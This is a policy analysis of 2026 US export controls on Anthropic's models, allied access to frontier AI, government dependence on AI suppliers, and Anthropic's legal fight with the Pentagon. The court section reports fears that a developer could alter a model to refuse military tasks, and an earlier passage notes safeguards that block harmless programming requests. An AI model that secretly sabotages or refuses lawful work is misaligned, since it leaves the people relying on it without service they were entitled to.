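At Évian, diplomats discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected foreigners access to advanced American models, mainly for cyber defence. Several delegations raised it with Lutnick at the opening dinner on 15 June. The diplomats had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies, and a scheme for companies could admit a French bank but leave out the French government. The White House said only that it had an "open line of communication" with allies.

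Macron expected progress within weeks. He also said the G7 would create a platform where democracies could define standards for frontier models, with a ministerial meeting planned for September, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" on 26 June, but for American institutions. Doubts about companies in allied countries may have been one obstacle to a wider list. Semafor reports that Washington worried that one partner with Mythos access, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. South Korea is a US treaty ally, so an alliance alone was evidently not enough for Washington to trust a company with access.

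The talks lost much of their urgency once the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the allied scheme does not appear to have been set up. Diplomatic pressure may have helped shorten the shutdown, but Lutnick and Anthropic agreed the terms for ending it, and no ally was party to the agreement.

### Review before release, and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had set up a much gentler procedure in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. It invites developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for security risks. Developers and officials can also choose trusted partners to receive a model early. According to the executive order, none of this creates a licensing requirement. An earlier version reportedly set a 90-day review period, until companies lobbied against it, according to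 Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before the launch, but this did not prevent the export controls. Other developers could conclude that they needed to get officials' agreement, not just inform them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first exemption. At the government's request, it initially gave the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it and the government worked out a repeatable process, and expected wider availability within weeks.

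A supervised rollout is less disruptive for foreign customers than a recall, because nobody has built anything on the model yet. The less obvious disadvantage is that if the first partners are mostly American, their foreign competitors start later, and a foreign government may have to defend its networks without a model that American agencies already use.

How voluntary the process is remains disputed. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). The same month, unnamed sources told CNBC that the White House would have to approve which companies received new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) links this to "Gold Eagle", a new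 government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

A White House official denied it, saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be true, because a developer may be legally free to refuse a request and still agree to it after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### Which rules govern allied access now

No published American rule guarantees allies access to frontier models or specifies when they may lose it. The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer applies, subject to Lutnick's conditions. The voluntary review remains, but its details are not public. The government was due to finish the review framework by 1 August. On 29 July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was nearly ready, though even the definition of a frontier model was still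 unclear.

By mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second unknown affects existing agreements such as Britain's with three developers, which depend on its AI Security Institute being able to test advanced models, ideally before release.

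The new controls in the November 2026 export regulation concern chips and computing power, according to Morrison Foerster, so they did not fill the gap. Abolishing the old licence category for model weights did not protect allies either, because Lutnick had not used that category in June. The Commerce Department could still send another is-informed letter to any developer, with the same immediate effect.

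Mayer Brown suggested a more predictable method in June. The department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on models that have them. A foreign ministry could then judge which models were at risk before building a service on them.

### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order is that the danger is real. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that simulated an attack on a company. Within 18 months, the best public models in these tests went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. No model finished it, but a full attempt cost about £65. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed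 badly, the consequences could have been serious.

A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The controls ended within three weeks, and Fable 5 returned with stronger safeguards. These also block more of the harmless requests that legitimate programmers make.

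None of this establishes that Fable 5 itself was dangerous enough to recall. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risks itself, but it has not published an assessment. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is a company's account of its regulator's view, but if it is accurate, the case for an emergency order is much weaker.

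Evidence supports the critics' complaints about procedure, and some of it comes from the government's own testimony. The department published no criteria. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said an is-informed letter did not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments all take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy in private letters to individual companies.

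Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models, which made the government's motive for the cutoff harder to judge. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. This gives reason to suspect revenge but doesn't prove it. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists the feud as one of several explanations in circulation and doubts that anyone will ever know which was decisive.

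Many cybersecurity professionals thought the order made their work harder. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

The evidence that the order drove customers towards Chinese models is weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised its "borderless access". A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana soon promised customers frontier abilities without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence. But training a competitive model takes longer than a few days, so the order could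 have affected the timing and advertising much more than the models themselves.

They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. They published this figure less than three weeks after the order, so most of the growth must have had other causes, and price is an obvious one. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, but gives no figures. The order clearly gave China's developers a good sales argument, but nobody has yet measured how many customers they gained from it.

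Tests of a newer Chinese model support both sides. In July, the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

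The American models therefore had abilities that foreigners could not download elsewhere, and an export control is only effective if that is true. But Kimi K3 could already break into a weakly defended network some of the time, and the Commerce Department cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had supported the order against Anthropic. When Kimi K3 appeared five weeks later, he called it "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

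## What do partner governments come to depend on?

The June 2026 shutdown did limited damage partly because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days. A ministry that had spent three years building its casework around the model would have lost far more. How much a government depends on a supply comes down to how likely it is to stop or change, how much harm that would do, and how long a replacement would take. A rough formula puts these together:

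expected cost per year = p × (h × t + s)

Here p is the chance of losing the supply in a given year, h is the net harm for each month without it, t is the number of months until a replacement works, and s is the one-off cost of switching. A ministry that can replace a tool in an afternoon hardly depends on it, even if the supplier is unreliable. If replacement takes two years, even a small chance of losing a good supplier matters. The formula also works for lesser changes, such as a worse model or a higher price, with a smaller h.

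A customer is locked in when it would prefer another supplier but stays because switching costs too much. Lock-in also lets the current supplier charge more. If switching would cost $10 million and a new contract lasts five years, the current supplier can charge almost $2 million a year more than an equally good competitor and still be the less expensive choice.

### Sovereignty as the ability to choose

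AI sovereignty is a state's ability to make and carry out its own decisions about the AI it uses, even if it doesn't build everything itself. Song and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence. In "maker" dependence, a government negotiates joint development or a transfer of technology; their example is Brazil's joint AI laboratories with China. A government in "taker" dependence adopts a finished system that it can hardly change or audit. Both kinds involve relying on foreigners, but a maker learns something it can use if the relationship ends.

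Officials and salespeople often use the word "sovereignty" loosely. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) uses four meanings from the political scientist Stephen Krasner: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. A cloud that keeps tax records in the country gives a government more control over what crosses its border, but it adds much less to the government's freedom from outside authority if a company under foreign law runs it.

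### Being cut off and being watched

Dependence becomes a political problem when another state can use it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how this happens in global networks. Payments and data tend to flow through a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and collect information from whatever passes through it (the "panopticon effect", after Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could see every inmate). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

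To use a hub on its territory against other states, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off from the internet. It could do both in financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, if its allies agreed. The June 2026 order used export law to cut foreigners off from a running AI model, but whether that was lawful is still unsettled.

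Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, but point out that the hub is now a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. This weakens some forms of lock-in. A ministry can change its AI model without persuading anyone else to move, whereas a bank that leaves a payment network loses its connection to every bank that stays. Any difficulty the ministry has in switching comes mainly from its own software and staff, and from the small number of comparable models.

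### Access to the model

A ministry that uses a closed model needs continued permission from the developer, which in turn needs permission from its home government. Buying through a cloud company does not remove either requirement. In June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the legal duty applied to the model's supplier. A ministry with contracts with two cloud companies would have had no protection if both served the same model.

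Washington can also restore access selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China or a promise to buy American products. A government could therefore lose some freedom in foreign policy even if it keeps the service.

Developers may also withdraw for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved Stargate UK. They may retire a model that is expensive to run, or get into financial trouble. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They think a failing developer would more likely be taken over than closed, but a new owner might charge more or improve the models more slowly.

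### Chips and updates

Dependence on chips causes harm more slowly. If the United States stops exports, chips already in a data centre keep working, so the government has time to react. It is harmed when it wants to expand or needs to replace old machines. Kazakhstan, for example, waited a long time for its first supercomputer because American export controls delayed the Nvidia chips.

Few governments can avoid this dependence by building at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index compiled by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Japan's Rapidus and France's SiPearl are working on domestic chips, but a country that designs its own chip may still need a foreign factory to make it.

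Singh and Sengupta argue that a country can start out in control of a model and gradually lose that control as engineers add foreign updates, retrain the model on users' feedback and connect it to outside services. A benefits office may test a model thoroughly in March and find that it treats some applicants differently after an update in April. Refusing the update would keep the model's behaviour stable, but it would also leave any security flaws unfixed and the model without information about newer laws. The office therefore needs people who can test each version for as long as it uses the model.

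### Data and foreign law

A government that requires companies to store its data in the country may still not control who has access to it. Singh and Sengupta therefore distinguish data localisation, which concerns where the data is, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology and legal authority over its operators. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad.

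Encryption helps less with AI than with ordinary storage. A ministry can encrypt its files and keep the keys, so the cloud company holds only unreadable data. But to summarise a file, a model has to work on the readable text. Specialised hardware can shield the text during processing (known in the industry as confidential computing), but the ministry then has to trust the hardware's maker.

The panopticon effect could matter most here. A foreign ministry's questions to a chatbot could reveal what it plans to say in a negotiation, whereas a payment record shows who paid whom. Yew and colleagues warn that cloud companies can sell foreign governments a sense of security while their data remains accessible to the United States. This warning concerns legal exposure and does not establish that American agencies read ministries' requests.

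### Prices and switching costs

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth over two years. A customer who can easily switch suppliers should get much of the saving, but the supplier may be able to keep it if the customer is locked in.

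A government signing an agreement can easily overlook some of the work that switching models would later require. Staff have to test the new model on old cases, rewrite the instructions they gave the old one, and connect the new one to their databases. Meinhardt and colleagues see a particular risk in OpenAI's data-centre partnerships, because Stargate sites are likely to serve only OpenAI's models. If OpenAI became a country's only source of frontier AI, the country would have no practical way to switch to another provider.

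There is little public evidence on what governments pay, so it is unclear whether any developer has yet used lock-in to raise the prices it charges a government.

### Staff skills

Suppliers often train the people who will use their products. According to Yew and colleagues, Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India and supported over 2,000 companies there. It also trains government and university scientists in Saudi Arabia. Like OpenAI's education programme, this training makes people familiar with one company's products, though they could use many of the skills with another supplier's products.

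Governments may also lose skills they already have. If a model drafts every decision, new caseworkers get less practice at writing them, and after several years the office may work more slowly by hand than it did before it bought the model. An interruption would then do more harm and take longer to recover from. This risk is plausible but so far poorly measured.

Yew and colleagues find a precedent in the oil industry. From the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership and control, but countries without the expertise to examine what the companies were doing could still end up with only "token authority". The comparison is imperfect because oil companies bought a resource from these countries, while AI companies sell them one. It is still a good reason to ask who in a ministry can check the supplier's work, as well as who owns the servers.

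### Language and values

English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use for training, while Arabic accounts for less than 1 per cent. A model with little training in a language may misread a citizen's letter or a legal term. Some countries therefore get a worse service than others, even when supply is uninterrupted.

Values are harder to judge, because a government's position does not necessarily reflect its people's values. GPT-4 once described ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the South Korean government's position. According to Yew and colleagues, this encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. Such a model could serve Korean speakers better but also be more likely to repeat the government's position. Singh and Sengupta raise a similar difficulty for India, where states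 and regional institutions may disagree with the central government about what is culturally acceptable.

Language is probably the easiest of these dependences to reduce. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Singapore's government has developed SEA-LION, a model family promoted as better than leading corporate models in Indonesian languages. But most such projects still start from American open-weight models, so they may inherit some of those models' assumptions.

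### What "sovereign" products change

A large industry now sells governments protection against these risks. In July 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what it offers, concentrating on Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, but also covering a selection of smaller companies around the world. They collected public announcements, company blogs and some press reports, and counted only projects that met set criteria. They counted Nvidia projects only if they were called "AI factories", which ruled out ordinary clusters of Nvidia chips. They excluded Amazon's regional data centres from their lowest tier because Amazon did not market them as sovereign.

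This method is good for finding out what companies sell and which foreign parts their products contain, but it cannot establish how often customers lose service or how long it would take them to leave. James Landay, one of the survey's four authors, is a consultant to Google.

The survey's main finding is that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Nvidia and the German company Deutsche Telekom, for example, offer an industrial AI cloud that reduces customers' reliance on Google, Microsoft and Amazon but increases their reliance on Nvidia. Sovereign Australia AI, a smaller supplier, sells computing and models designed for Australia but runs them on Nvidia chips. All the smaller companies in the survey had notable foreign dependences.

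The survey also found benefits. Many of the products keep citizens' data in the country, and some have given local developers their first access to advanced chips. A government can also benefit from changing the form of its dependence, even if the old and new suppliers are both American. It gains time, for example, by replacing a service that somebody can switch off in an hour with chips that will run for years.

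Meinhardt and colleagues sort the sovereign clouds into three tiers:

| Tier | Who runs it | What the customer gains | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard cloud with added controls | The American cloud company | Local storage and processing; in some products, encryption keys that the company does not hold | American orders still bind the operator |
| 2. Partner-run cloud | A local company using American technology | Local staff and a local legal entity, which make foreign demands for data harder to enforce | The partner still needs American software and updates |
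| 3. Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff at a secure site | Service can continue if the outside connection fails | New chips, repairs and updates still come from abroad |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is hard to place in the table. It is separate from Amazon's worldwide network, and only staff who live in the EU operate it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. The survey puts it in the second tier but notes that it gives less legal protection than a cloud owned by a local partner. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest suspension orders in court, which suggests that neither company thinks technical controls put it beyond American law.

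Disconnected clouds offer the most protection, but many are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how disconnected they are. Even these clouds determine only where the model runs and who maintains the machines, so a ministry still needs the developer's agreement to install a closed frontier model on one.

### Frontier models and cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. Attackers can already use capable models by downloading open-weight ones or misusing ordinary accounts. Each attempt costs them less than it would with skilled human hackers, so they can make many more. Defenders need similarly capable models to keep up, but a foreign government can cut off their access. An allied country could then lose the best defensive tools while its attackers keep nearly equivalent ones.

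Some good evidence shows that AI helps defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that had been known only to attackers. Developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. IBM's annual study finds that organisations that use AI and automation extensively in security save more than $2 million per breach on average. This figure is weaker evidence for frontier models, because it also covers simpler tools and the organisations that buy these products may be better run.

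The case for frontier access rests on the hardest tasks. When the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026, one test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. A defender with only Kimi K3 would have had a poor idea of which flaws were the most dangerous.

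Woodward and Rogoyski point out, however, that basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions. Attackers get in through outdated software, unchanged passwords and services that should not be on the public internet. A country with limited money would almost certainly get more protection today from fixing these than from training a model. Much of the daily work of defence, such as sorting alerts and prioritising updates, doesn't need a frontier model.

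Finding a flaw also helps only if somebody fixes it. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A hospital with two overworked technicians would gain little from a longer list of flaws. Frontier access is therefore most valuable to national cyber agencies and large software makers, which can act on what they find.

The cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warn that they expect frontier models to make existing assessments of cyber risk obsolete "in months, not years", according to Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*.

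### A ministry that loses its model

A worked example with invented figures shows how the different kinds of dependence add up. A benefits ministry receives 60,000 applications a month. A caseworker can handle 40 a month by hand, or 60 with a closed model that summarises files and drafts decisions. The ministry has therefore cut its caseworkers from 1,500 to 1,000, each costing $4,000 a month. Each month it saves $2 million on staff and pays $500,000 for the model, a net saving of $18 million a year.

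The model runs in a data centre in the capital. A local company owns the building, while the American developer operates the model and controls its weights. The ministry's requests never leave the country.

| What goes wrong | Does local hosting help? |
|---|---|
| An undersea cable breaks | Yes, because requests stay in the country |
| The developer's foreign data centres fail | Yes, if the local site can run without them |
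| A foreign court demands case files | Partly; it depends on who operates the site and who holds the keys |
| Washington orders the developer to stop the service | No, because the developer has to obey |
| The developer retires the model or raises its price | No, unless the contract forbids it |
| The model misreads a minority language | No |
| Fire or an attack destroys the local site | No, and the ministry is worse off if it has no second site |

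Suppose Washington orders the developer to stop serving the ministry, which needs six months to switch to another model. The ministry's 1,000 caseworkers can process only 40,000 applications a month by hand. It covers the remaining 20,000 with temporary staff and overtime, at $150 per application, 50% more than usual.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary staff and overtime | 20,000 cases × $150 × 6 months | $18.00 million |
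| Engineers to connect the new model | 20 people × $12,000 × 6 months | $1.44 million |
| Tests on past cases | 10,000 cases × $100 | $1.00 million |
| Retraining | 1,000 caseworkers × 3 days × $200 | $0.60 million |
| Tender and legal work | Fixed sum | $0.50 million |
| Old subscription no longer paid | $500,000 × 6 months | −$3.00 million |
| Total | | $18.54 million |

The interruption costs slightly more than the model saves in a year. Most of the cost is for work the model used to do, and only $3.54 million is for the switch itself. If the ministry could do the same switching work in one month, the total would fall to about $6 million. A procurement office that looks only at the price of switching would miss most of the risk.

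If caseworkers were out of practice and managed only 35 applications a month by hand, the total cost of the interruption would rise to about $23 million. It would rise further if other ministries used the same model, because they would all be looking for temporary staff at once. If no temporary staff were available, 120,000 applications would be waiting after six months, many from people who need the money for rent.

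With a 5 per cent chance of such an interruption each year, the expected cost is about $930,000 a year. That does not justify building a national backup for this ministry alone, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The expense might be justified if dozens of ministries, hospitals and utilities shared the infrastructure.

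### Leverage, reputation and the cost of refusal

Some scholars think this view of dependence is too one-sided. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks make states depend on each other, so coercion also hurts the state that uses it. They expected the imbalances to shrink as other hubs developed. Farrell and Newman replied that networks tend to become more centralised, because large hubs attract more users.

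Recent events support parts of both arguments. By 2025, the United States had begun to suffer the kind of coercion it had used on others, according to Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy*. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* cites a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Some American partners also have something to bargain with. South Korea has its memory chips, and the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips.

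Most partner governments have no such advantage. Losing one small country's subscriptions would hardly affect a developer, while the country might notice within hours if it lost the service. Foreign customers together matter much more to developers, and Woodward and Rogoyski think growing foreign revenue makes developers reluctant to cut off service. But the June 2026 order showed that the US government can force them to do it anyway.

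Suppliers also have a reputation for reliability to protect. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS satellites less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The United States therefore has good reason to worry that unreliable access to AI will push allies towards alternatives.

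Reputation restrains the US government less than it restrains a developer. A customer who is angry with Anthropic can move to OpenAI, but this doesn't punish the government, whose orders bind both companies. An alternative can also take a long time to build. Europe spent decades and a great deal of money on Galileo, its satellite navigation system, while a ministry that loses its model needs a replacement within months.

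The most persuasive reply is that refusing frontier models also has a cost. Song and colleagues argue that countries which can't use the best systems will become dependent on those that can, and less able to defend themselves or run good public services. Singh and Sengupta turn the choice into a formula. They let O stand for openness to foreign AI, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation. The benefits grow more slowly as openness increases, while the risk grows at a steady rate. The best level is then

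O = (1 − α)g / (λc) − 1/k

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Here α is the weight a government puts on sovereignty, g and k describe how large the benefits are and how quickly they level off, c is the cost of exposure, and λ is how much the government fears it. Openness should rise with the benefits and fall with the risk. The formula is useful for seeing what a disagreement is about, but nobody has measured most of these quantities, and the preference for a middle course comes largely from the shapes of the curves Singh and Sengupta chose.

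In the invented example, refusing the model would cost the ministry $18 million every year to avoid an expected loss of less than $1 million. Refusing would save money only if an interruption were almost certain each year. Refusing could still be right for an ambulance service, where a one-hour interruption might kill people and no later saving would make up for it.

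## Can developers defy governments, including their own?

A company can refuse to serve a government if no law compels it to and it can afford to lose the business. In February 2026 Anthropic, a US company, rejected the US Defense Department's terms for using its Claude models. The department replaced Claude within eight months, and the two are still in court over how far the department could punish the company.

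### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

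In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also thought surveillance law was out of date. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* reports the company's concern that AI could automatically build a "comprehensive picture of any person's life". An agency might obtain each piece of information lawfully, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

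Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told him that his concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label is meant for companies that endanger national security, while using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to it.

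The surveillance limit protected only Americans. It would not have stopped the department from using Claude to monitor people in Chile or France, so partner governments had less at stake in this part of the dispute than the publicity suggested.

### The blacklisting

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that already relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

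Congress created the designation to keep adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and the government had never before applied it to an American company. Hegseth used two laws. Judge Lin found that the first let him keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems, but did not let him forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. In court, the government's lawyers defended a much narrower restriction than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, or even to write software for a military system.

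Anthropic estimated that the broader version would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. The government did not rebut this estimate.

Officials kept trying to work with the company anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had started using it. Judge Lin took this as evidence that the government did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The officials' conduct also suggests that a developer with an unusually capable model has some protection, because even an angry government may want the model.

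### OpenAI's competing contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists much the same prohibitions as Anthropic's, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions, such as giving citizens "social credit" scores. The two companies wrote and enforced their limits differently.

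| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with data the government buys |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires a human |
| Where the model runs | On systems that the department or its contractors control | In the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
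| How the company enforces its limits | By contract only; it cannot see requests or switch the model off | By contract, automatic checks and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI accepted the phrase Anthropic had rejected, so the department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to the stated limits. The limit on weapons is the weaker one, because the department writes some of the policies on when a human must be in control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. But the published clause dates only one directive, from January 2023, not department policy in general, so the protection could depend on how a court reads that clause.

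On 27 February, Amodei called OpenAI's reported safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later reached the press. OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause on 2 March. The new wording covers data the government buys, which was close to Amodei's main worry. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

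OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic could not reach a model it had already delivered. OpenAI runs its models itself and can update the software that checks for forbidden uses. The department therefore accepted from OpenAI a kind of control that it had called dangerous for Anthropic to have. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation, and asked it to offer all developers the terms OpenAI had received.

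### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the first one. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under the statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it did not trust the company. Judge Lin added that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

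The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

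The judges disagreed mainly about how much evidence the government needs. Judge Lin looked for a reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models and found none. The appeals court left more of that judgement to Hegseth. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

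This fear is more plausible than the fear of a remote shutdown, because a developer trains every new version and could make it refuse certain tasks. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an army cannot plan well if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they use it, and they would probably notice if a model refused ordinary tasks, though no test covers everything that could happen in a war.

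On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the president. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, while Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to contractors' civilian businesses.

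### How long it took to replace Claude

In early March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but they missed the deadline. In September officials still had classified work to move and hoped to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) adds that the department had used Claude to analyse intelligence in a system called Maven and had to move that work to other models. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

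The whole process took about seven months, slightly longer than the six months in the earlier example of a benefits ministry that loses its model. The Defense Department had far more money than such a ministry, and Claude kept working while the department prepared the replacements. A partner government that lost its model overnight would have neither advantage.

The department could also turn to OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic could therefore keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the American military from using AI in them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but it could have had that power only if the other developers had also refused or if their models had been much worse.

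### Deciding who gets the strongest models

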